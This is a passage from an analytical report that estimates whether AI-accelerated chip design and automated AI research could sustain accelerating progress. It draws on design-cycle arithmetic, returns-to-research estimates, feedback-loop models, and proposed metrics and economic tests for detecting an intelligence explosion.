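| Fabrication, assembly and production testing | 20% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Testing and qualifying the first silicon | 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
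| Whole project | 100% | 1.16 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| Growth a year, if the old cycle took 30 months | | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| The same, with half of gains from process nodes | | 35% | 41% | 52% |

The last two rows are this report's calculations, which apply Wang's speed-ups to the 30-month example. His central scenario, in which the three stages before fabrication together become nearly twice as fast, gives almost the same result as halving design time. This agreement shows that the result holds when the project is divided up differently, but it isn't independent evidence, because the arithmetic is the same and he assumed similar shares of project time. His projects also end with a qualified chip, so volume production would add months that hardly speed up.

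Wang thinks avoiding respins may matter more than any of these speed-ups. The expected length of a project is the time for one pass plus, for each possible respin, its probability times the delay it causes. If a respin adds six months and better verification cut the chance of needing one from the 95% in the 2026 survey to 50%, the average project would save 2.7 months. That is 15% of an 18-month design time, and projects would save it even if verification itself became no faster.

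### Many specialised chips

Faster design could also produce different chips, whereas the calculation so far assumes that it only produces the same chips sooner. A chip built for one job can leave out the machinery that lets a general processor run any program, and *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016) says this could improve energy efficiency by orders of magnitude. The cost of engineering each design restricts such chips to products that sell in large numbers. *Arch2030* (2016) argued that lowering this cost would extend the benefit to every kind of application.

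Faster design could greatly reduce the cost of chips made in small numbers. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each engineer, that is $750 million. Spread over three million chips, it adds $250 to each, which is small compared with the $26,000–30,000 that Epoch AI estimates buyers paid for an H100. Over 10,000 chips it adds $75,000 to each, and nobody would build them. If AI cut the effort to a tenth, the design cost would fall to $7,500 a chip, and a market of 10,000 might be enough. A specialised chip could also be simpler to design than a GPU, although Dally warns that the specialised circuit is often the easy part. He and a student built a chip for comparing genetic sequences, and he thinks the code for its core would take an afternoon to write. Most of the work is in the memory system and the on-chip network.

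In the Bitcoin data, the best mining chips did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an ordinary processor. Most of the design-related share of that gain came from moving to new kinds of chip. Once miners had custom chips, further design improvements added only about a factor of two. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, writing for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, concluded that "Optimization gains are non-recurring", since an application can move to its own chip only once.

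AI made most of that jump years ago. Dally says the overhead of handling instructions is down to about 11% in Nvidia's current GPUs. Removing it entirely would therefore yield at most about 12% more work for the same energy. Jalapeño has a larger lead over Blackwell, doing 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt in OpenAI's tests, but energy efficiency improves by about that much in one to two years at the trend rate of 40% a year.

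Custom chips look even better on price, but Nvidia's profit margin could account for the whole difference. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The data uses what Google pays to have its chips made, but what Nvidia's customers pay for theirs, which includes Nvidia's gross margin of roughly 70%. Cheap design could still let more buyers avoid that margin, which would lower the price of computing once without making chips any better.

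A better case for specialisation is that AI workloads keep changing. Dally opposes hard-wiring a particular method into a chip, because somebody may invent a better one before the chip is old. Faster design weakens his objection, since a team with a 21-month cycle doesn't have to guess as far ahead as one with a 30-month cycle. There may be a lot to gain from fitting chips more closely to their workloads. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure includes memory and the connections between chips, so recent hardware seems to suit this work much better than its arithmetic speed suggests. If AI models keep changing, one-off gains may remain available for some time.

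### More attempts and better processes

A firm could also keep its schedule and use faster design to try more versions of each chip. Suppose the performance of finished designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the best of 10 designs would be 8% better than a typical one, the best of 100 13% better, and the best of 1,000 16% better. If each generation built on the best design from the last, growth in the 30-month example would rise from 32% a year to 36%, 38% and 40%, respectively.

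By this estimate, a thousand attempts help about as much as halving design time when nodes supply half the gains. The 5% is a guess, but it is of the same order as the improvements of up to 14% in AMD's refined circuits. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, and every serious candidate needs checking. At 72 hours per evaluation, a thousand layouts of one block would occupy about 430 machines for a week. A large firm can afford that for one block, but probably not for every block at every stage.

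AI could speed up hardware progress most by making new process nodes arrive sooner. If nodes arrived every 20 months instead of every 30 and design time also halved, growth would reach 50% a year, compared with 40% from faster design alone. If nodes arrived twice as often and design time halved, growth would reach 61%.

Whether AI can do this depends on how much of process research is thinking and simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. In process research, engineers can simulate a transistor or a mask pattern, but they need wafers to find out whether a new material causes defects or whether the process works a billion times in a row. An AI that chose experiments better could reduce the number of passes through the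 factory, which would save more time than analysing each result faster.

No manufacturer has published a figure for how much AI shortens the development of a node, and public schedules show no change. TSMC took about three years to get from 3 to 2 nanometres, and in April 2025 it scheduled its next full node, A14, for 2028, another gap of about three years. TSMC did most of the work on the 2-nanometre process before capable AI agents existed, so the first node they could have helped develop from the start is still years from production.

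## Estimating whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A firm that halves its design time gets better chips sooner. For progress to keep speeding up, those chips must also shorten the next project by enough to offset its added difficulty. Otherwise AI speeds up design only once, and rising difficulty may gradually cancel that gain.

### Better engineers and harder tasks

Robin Hanson made the standard objection in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He argued that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because design tasks had also become harder.

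Hanson was criticizing a common picture of the intelligence explosion, in which an engineer works on making itself 1% smarter. If that task stays equally hard, the result is singular growth. Hanson expected it to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less, and factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. He thought a single gain in thinking speed would cause a single jump in output, with no lasting effect on growth.

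The "Curve of Capability" (2010) argues that each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of capability, as it does in chess programs, and applies this to chip design. Each generation of computers helps design the next, but designing the next one in the same time takes twice as much computing power. So the feedback already exists, but it only keeps the pace of design constant, because each new generation uses up all the extra power the previous one supplied.

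The author gave no data for that factor of two. If each generation needed only 1.5 times as much computing to design, some computing power would be left over to speed up design. The steady pace of Moore's law is consistent with design requirements growing exactly as fast as computing power, but also with human engineers setting the pace while computing power has little effect.

The argument has one exception. Our ancestors' brains only tripled in size over five or six million years, yet their abilities increased greatly because symbolic thought was the one thing missing from an already highly developed brain. The author saw no such gap in computing. But chip design arguably had one until recently, since software could simulate and route a circuit but couldn't read a specification or decide what to do about a failed test. AI agents can now do both, which could produce a large one-time jump.

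The usual reply to Hanson is that human labour was the bottleneck. Faster simulation helps little if the project is held up until an engineer reads the results. In Moravec's equation for humans and computers working together, computers barely affect the pace until their contribution approaches that of the humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide research effort is growing at under 5% a year, and that the cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's cognitive labour is similar in size to that of humans, the total will grow much faster than it ever has.

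Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalled asking Ray Kurzweil in 2001 why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same rate after machines reached a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that progress might become harder as fast as the machines became more capable. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He thought the pace of Moore's law "should be a function of the engineers", so faster engineers would speed it up.

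The reply shows that decades of steady progress don't rule out a later acceleration, but Hanson could still be right about difficulty. Even with a large supply of AI engineers, the problems could get harder faster than the number of engineers grows. The outcome depends on how fast difficulty rises, which economists have tried to measure.

### An equation for the feedback

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation in 1995, and Ord explains how researchers now apply it to AI:

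d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

- *A* is the level of technology, such as the performance of a chip, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If it is 0.75, twice as many researchers get about 1.7 times as much done.
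- *β*, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If it is 0.2, a fixed team's percentage growth rate falls by 13% each time *A* doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Steady exponential growth needs a research force that keeps growing.

AI changes the equation because better chips can supply the researchers. Let *C* be the number of chips that run AI engineers and *A* the work each chip can do. Then *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

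d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

Each doubling of chip performance comes sooner than the last if the exponent of *A* is greater than 1, that is, if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the added research more than offsets the added difficulty. If *λ* is smaller than *β*, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI engineers keeps rising.

History can show which is larger. Dividing the first equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*). If that rate has stayed constant, *L*^*λ* must have grown as fast as *A*^*β*, so

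growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L* = *λ*/*β*.

The returns to research are the number of times performance doubles each time research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, growth can sustain itself.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known estimate for chips. They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

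By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Transistor density meanwhile doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to that rate as a researcher in 1971.

The same figures give an estimate of the returns to research. Over 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times while research effort rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Dividing density's annual growth rate of 35% by effort's 6.8% gives the same result.

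The result depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with several definitions of research effort, and the last column below converts each result into returns to research.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Density doublings per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor share of every firm's research | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chip | 11-fold | 6.2 |
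| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chip | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 2.5 |

The last two rows understate the returns. In 1971 Intel was a small company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so much of the increase in research effort reflects its own growth. Even so, the returns are well above 1. If they had been exactly 1, research effort would have risen three-million-fold, as density did. Yudkowsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's point that Intel's workforce has not grown on that scale.

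These numbers already account for Hanson's objection. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers than in 1971, and the industry still needed 18 times the effort to keep the same pace. The value of *β* therefore includes the effect of better computers.

The true figure could be lower for several reasons. Strictly, returns should be measured against all the research done so far, rather than each year's effort. If the research done by 1971 amounted to only about seven years of work at that year's rate, the cumulative total rose about 37-fold and the returns were closer to 4. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that density grew at a constant rate, and their data ends in 2014. If density now doubled only every three years while effort grew as before, the returns would be 3.4. The true figure could also be higher, because any early research missing from the data would make effort appear to have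 grown faster than it did.

### How one study supports opposite conclusions

Sceptics and people who expect an explosion are both right about the data, but they are answering different questions. Sceptics emphasise the 18-fold rise in effort, which shows that a fixed research force could not have kept Moore's law going. People who expect an explosion emphasise the five doublings, which show what might happen if the research force grew along with the chips.

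In the past, each time density rose 32-fold, or five doublings, the industry needed about twice the research effort to keep improving chips at the same pace. If AI engineers did all the research and their number grew in proportion to density, the same rise would produce 32 times as many engineers, about sixteen times as many as needed to keep that pace. With *λ* equal to 1, chips would then improve about sixteen times as fast.

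Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, argues that the rise in research effort is surprising only to someone who expects growth to be exponential by default. It uses a slightly higher estimate of that rise, 25 times as many researchers, and points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density adds far more density than the first doubling did.

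The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. An AI may fish better than a human, but it faces the same pond. He uses the 18-fold rise against Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains the formula

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improvement.

Bostrom supposed that people doubled the capacity of AI systems every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, a rate he thought was in line with Moore's law and better software. The effort needed for each further unit of improvement would then be inversely proportional to the capacity already reached. If the system took over its own design work, with effort proportional to its capacity, the rate of improvement would be proportional to the square of its capacity, which is also singular growth.

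Thorstad is right that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, but Bostrom's formula still predicts an explosion when we correct for the increase. With returns of 5 and *λ* equal to 1, *β* is 0.2 and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.8, still far above 1. Thorstad concludes that hardware gains have become harder. This is true of each percentage gain, but he defines difficulty as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. By that definition, hardware gains became more than 150,000 times easier, because density rose three-million-fold while effort rose only 18-fold.

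His better argument is that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, so a chip that is twice as fast won't make an AI engineer twice as clever.

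The equation doesn't require AI engineers to become more able, because *L* counts engineers and twice as much computing power can run twice as many of them. But *λ* could be low if many engineers working at once duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this objection to inferring an explosion from past growth rates. Bloom and colleagues also expect *λ* to be lower when effort rises suddenly than when it rises over decades. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its effort 18-fold, whereas AI labour could grow that much in a year or two.

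If *λ* were only 0.5 for such a sudden increase and *β* were still 0.2, the exponent would be 1.3. Progress would still accelerate, but more gradually, with each doubling taking 81% as long as the one before, compared with 57% if *λ* were 1.

### Research that AI labour cannot replace

The way the study measures effort weakens the inference from past returns to future acceleration. Bloom and colleagues convert research budgets into a number of researchers, although those budgets also pay for machines, materials and test wafers. This suits their purpose, but adding AI engineers wouldn't replace the lithography machines and other equipment that research needs.

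Suppose research needs both labour and equipment, and extra labour can partly compensate for a shortage of equipment. In the simplest such model, if labour accounts for half of research spending, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by √2, or about 1.41. Growth then feeds itself only if labour's share multiplied by the returns is greater than 1. AI labour would therefore have to account for more than a fifth of research spending if returns are 5, and more than two fifths if they are 2.5.

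The table shows how long each doubling of performance would take compared with the one before, if spending on everything except AI labour stayed the same and *λ* were 1.

| Share of research that AI labour supplies | With returns of 5 | With returns of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 66% |
| 50% | 81% | 93% |
| 30% | 93% | 107% |
| 20% | 100% | 115% |
| 10% | 107% | 123% |

Wages almost certainly make up more than a fifth of chip research spending, so on the main estimate, fully automating the workforce would be enough to make progress accelerate. Partial automation might not be enough. AI that did only a tenth of the research would speed up progress at first, but each doubling would still take longer than the last unless budgets kept growing.

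These results assume that labour can replace equipment without limit, which is doubtful. A million AI engineers could plan experiments, but if the factory can run only a hundred test wafers this month, most of those experiments may have to wait. Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit research, just as they limit a chip project under Amdahl's law.

With a limit like that, AI speeds up research only once. Suppose half of research is physical experiments that take as long as before, and AI does the other half instantly. Research effort then doubles and stays at that level. With returns of 5, chips would start doubling every year instead of every two. As ideas became harder to find, the pace would fall back to the old rate after five doublings. Those five doublings would take about seven years instead of ten, and growth would keep slowing afterward.

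Even a one-off gain can be very large. If research effort rose tenfold, the next 16 to 17 doublings would take thirteen years instead of thirty-three, and then the pace would fall back to the old rate. Shrinking transistors alone couldn't raise density that far, because every dimension would have to shrink about 300-fold, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Engineers could still improve chips in other ways, but nobody knows whether those would bring similar returns.

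Past data can't show how well labour can replace equipment, because chip firms increased both together. Better-chosen experiments and more simulation would loosen the limit set by equipment, but some work would still require real wafers.

The research that produced the returns also differs from the research AI is speeding up. The density figures mainly reflect progress in manufacturing, while AI agents have so far mainly helped with design. Returns to design may have been high too, given Dally's thousandfold gain, but part of that gain can't be repeated.

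The equation also leaves out the time needed to make and install the chips on which the AI engineers run. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, separates improvements in chip technology from the production of more chips. It gives a probability of about 65% that feedback through chip technology would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress, and about 80% for feedback through chip production. Both figures are the authors' judgements. High past returns make 65% reasonable for the long run, but the condition would be met whether progress accelerated over five years or several decades.

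### Combining hardware and software research

Hardware research doesn't have to accelerate on its own, because better software also increases the amount of AI labour. A more efficient AI model takes fewer chips to run, so the same hardware can run more AI engineers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another in this way.

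Their model has two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The chip industry has had the second kind for decades, with sales of each generation of chips helping to pay for research on the next. This feedback produced steady growth because research budgets rose much more slowly than transistor density.

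In a simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields led to a singularity within six years. A simplified example shows how that 5% could matter. Suppose software research has returns of 0.8, so that even when AI does all of it, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose also that hardware research has returns of 5 but AI does only 5% of it. Hardware research then contributes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is far too little to make progress accelerate on its own.

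If both fields draw on the same AI labour, however, their contributions add up to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, which is above 1, so each round of combined progress supports a larger one. Because hardware's returns are high, automating a small share of hardware research is enough to cross the threshold, provided that the software loop is already close to it. If software's returns were 0.5 instead, AI would have to do more than 10% of hardware research to bring the total above 1.

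The result in this example is sensitive to the hardware returns. With returns of 2.5, the same 5% would contribute only 0.125, and the total would fall to 0.925. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks did not overturn their result if tasks were automated fast enough. For chips, those tasks would eventually have to include running experiments in a factory, which takes machines and time as well as intelligence.

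Ord thinks many economic models of this general type may underestimate what AI could do, because they describe growth in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence. But he also thinks they make singular growth look easier than it is, because they leave out generation time.

The second reservation is serious for hardware. Even if AI halved design time, the 30-month cycle would still take 21 months, so only three complete generations of chips would fit into six years. On that schedule, any runaway improvement would have to come mostly from software, with hardware adding a few large steps.

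## Checking for an intelligence explosion that chip data would miss

An intelligence explosion could begin while chip design continued at its usual pace. AI systems could find better ways to train and run AI models on existing chips, use the improved models to find further improvements, and repeat this many times before the next generation of chips arrived. Someone who measured only hardware cycles would see no change and wrongly conclude that no explosion was under way. They could also easily report an explosion that wasn't happening if they relied on the growth of computing power, because companies can speed that up just by spending more.

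AI software already improves faster than chips. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. That compounds to a 16-fold gain over a 30-month hardware cycle, while Epoch AI's trend for the arithmetic speed of a single chip gives about a twofold gain. If AI doubled the pace of software research, the software gain over the same period would be 243-fold, but chip design times would not change.

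### Three loops and their delays

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delay and the chip-production loop the longest.

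| Loop | What holds up each round | Rough delay | Where acceleration would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | Days to months | Efficiency of AI models on fixed hardware |
| Chip technology | Design, fabrication and testing | 21–30 months | Hardware cycles and chip performance |
| Chip production | Building and equipping factories | 18–24 months for the building, then fabrication | Number of chips made |

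Hardware cycles track only the chip-technology loop. More factories would raise the number of chips without improving them or bringing new designs out sooner, so the test would miss an explosion in chip production as well. It would also detect a software explosion late because, in the 30-month example, even a chip that the new AI engineers designed instantly would need 12 months of fabrication, testing and ramp-up before anyone could use it.

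The loops can also operate at the same time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that better chips, and more of them, could still drive an explosion if software improvements alone were too weak, so finding no acceleration in one loop is only weak evidence about the others.

### When software alone would be enough

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the software loop in detail. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument depends on three conditions.

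1. AI does all or nearly all of the research. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
2. Returns to research in software are above 1, so that each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs.
3. Nothing else that research depends on holds it back, such as computing power for experiments, data, or the time a training run takes. A run can last three months or more, which sets a minimum generation time unless developers keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

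For the second condition, they rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who put the returns at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, so the data are also consistent with a loop that fades. The average of the central estimates gives the series that Li and colleagues analysed, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

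The averaged estimates behind that calculation put *λ* at 1.40, above its usual limit of 1, so doubling the number of researchers would get 2.6 times as much done. A plausible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimates include its effect in *λ*. Limiting *λ* to 1 while keeping the same returns lengthens the 17 months to about 23. If growing computing power also inflated the returns, as Chan, Winter and colleagues suspect, the true returns could be below 1.

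### The case that limited computing power would stop it

AI labour would be plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But running them would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

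A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to test it. If a small trial is enough, AI researchers can run a huge number of them. But some methods may show a benefit only near the size of the largest models. Each trial then uses a fixed fraction of the compute for a full training run, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many trials a year, however many researchers propose them. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit. They reduce the compute a given trial needs, but they make the full training run more powerful to the same degree, so the next trial has to be larger to be informative. According to Whitfill and Wu's (2025) analysis of the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in this way.

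*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the size of the training run mattered. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times that size. A small trial would have understated the gain fourfold. It would still have shown that the transformer was more efficient, which may be all that a researcher needs from it.

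The compute objection depends on how well small trials predict results at full size, and the public evidence doesn't settle that. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and an AI workforce could work on improving these predictions. It could also choose its trials more carefully, which would weaken the objection because learning as much from half as many trials is equivalent to doubling the compute available for them.

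### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

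The success rate doubled in seven months, but research did not necessarily become twice as fast. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time. The researcher would still do the other 54%, so the same work would get done at most 1.85 times as fast. Failed attempts and checking would reduce that gain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could fall as they came to trust agents with harder ones.

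OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but that measures running time rather than achievement, and little of their output concerned high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck.

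Spending on agents is an even poorer guide to progress. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A fourfold rise in two months indicates that researchers find agents worth using, or that the company encourages their use, but nobody would expect discoveries to rise fourfold as a result.

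Models are better at coding than at work that takes judgement, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes such work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability and that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check each answer, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is good.

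METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of research speed. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI supplied just over half of the added speed, progress was about a third faster than it would have been without AI. With the same share at the low end of the range, it would have been 13% faster.

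This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which chip data would not have revealed, but it's weaker evidence of an explosion. METR measured progress partly with an index that combines benchmark scores, and twice as many points a year need not mean twice as much progress. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, and he bases his case for steady acceleration on unreleased models. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that matters most for judging whether the speed-up will repeat.

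Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could report regularly, half a dozen of which bear on the speed of research.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Actual progress in efficiency | Larger training runs can cause some of the gain |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
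| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities change too |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Which kinds of work AI helps | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Number of researchers | Falls if AI replaces them | May rise while AI makes each researcher more valuable |
| Computing's share of research spending | Replacement of labour by AI | Rises with chip budgets even without automation |

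Of these, only the computing needed to reach a fixed score measures the result of research. The others measure effort, opinion or potential, and are most useful for explaining why efficiency changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish several figures of this kind, but that neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

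### Separating money from feedback

Rising spending can produce the opposite error, a false positive. The total computing power of the AI chips sold in a year equals spending on them multiplied by computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the total grew by about 150% a year and computing power per dollar by 49%, so spending must have grown by about 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than half of the total's growth.

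The table compares two ways in which growth in the total could rise from 150% to 250% a year.

| Scenario | Growth in spending | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 68% | 49% | 150% |
| Buyers spend more | 135% | 49% | 250% |
| Chips improve faster | 68% | 108% | 250% |

The total can accelerate because buyers spend more, even if chips improve no faster than before. Someone who tracked only the total couldn't tell this apart from an acceleration caused by faster chip improvement.

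Even a faster rise in computing per dollar could have causes other than AI. Sellers may have cut their profit margins, or designers may have switched to numbers with fewer bits. These effects are fairly easy to remove by using manufacturing costs instead of prices and comparing chips at the same bit length, size and power. Research budgets are harder to allow for. If chip firms doubled their engineers and equipment, chips might improve up to twice as fast at first without any help from AI. Only acceleration beyond what the extra people and equipment would have produced is evidence of feedback.

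AI research has the same problem. The average OpenAI researcher ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly. Experiments per unit of computing power would be a fairer measure, if the experiments stayed about the same size.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter criterion, under which acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who cite this work, wrote in September 2026 that gains from automation had not reached the level needed for this, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Checking directly would require a period of flat budgets, which no leading AI company has had. A company could instead randomly choose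 which projects use AI, keeping staff and computing power equal. This would measure AI's contribution at one moment, so the company would have to repeat the trial to see whether the contribution was growing.

Money is part of the feedback when a developer spends its revenue from AI on chips, because better AI has then led to more computing power, as in the economic loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model. Investors' money is different because they can fund years of growth based on expected profits. A company's accounts would show how much of its chip spending came from each source.

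### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A large enough explosion should eventually show up in the whole economy, whichever feedback loop drives it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for. He defines a singularity as economic growth that keeps accelerating as computing replaces other inputs, so whether one happens depends mainly on how easily computing can replace them.

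This could happen through consumer spending or through production. If people spend a growing share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes the largest. If they don't, slowly improving services such as nursing take up more and more of the economy and hold back growth. On the production side, if machines can easily replace workers, the economy can accumulate machines much faster than it can add people. Productivity growth should then keep rising, the owners of capital should receive an ever larger share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital.

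Nordhaus ran seven such tests, mostly on US data, and five came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. The two positive results were a rising share of income for capital and a rising share of information technology within capital. But at their recent pace, both shares would have taken about a century to reach the levels that a singularity implies.

Nordhaus's test requires productivity growth that keeps rising, so a year or two of fast growth wouldn't be enough to reverse the result on productivity. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1947. It grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and then slowed again.

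Labour's share of income looks more like what Nordhaus's model predicts. Pay and benefits made up about 56% of US gross domestic income in 2000 and about 52% in 2023, a fall of roughly a fifth of a percentage point a year. At that rate the share would take more than two centuries to reach zero.

Even a faster fall in labour's share could have causes other than automation. When data-centre owners buy chips from Nvidia at its high profit margins, much of the money becomes profit, which lowers labour's share even if no machine replaces a worker. Similarly, building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them later makes anyone more productive.

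Nordhaus's tests would detect a software explosion late. AI developers employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, so their research could become several times as fast without noticeably raising national productivity until other industries adopted the results. The tests are better at ruling out an economic singularity already well under way than at detecting the start of an intelligence explosion.

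## Deciding in advance what results would count for or against

Jalapeño took 9, 12, 16 or 19 months to design, depending on which start date is used, and nobody had chosen one before the tape-out. A test on future chips involves many similar choices. Whoever designs the test should register them, which means publishing them with a date before anyone knows the results. Otherwise believers and sceptics can each pick the figures that suit them.

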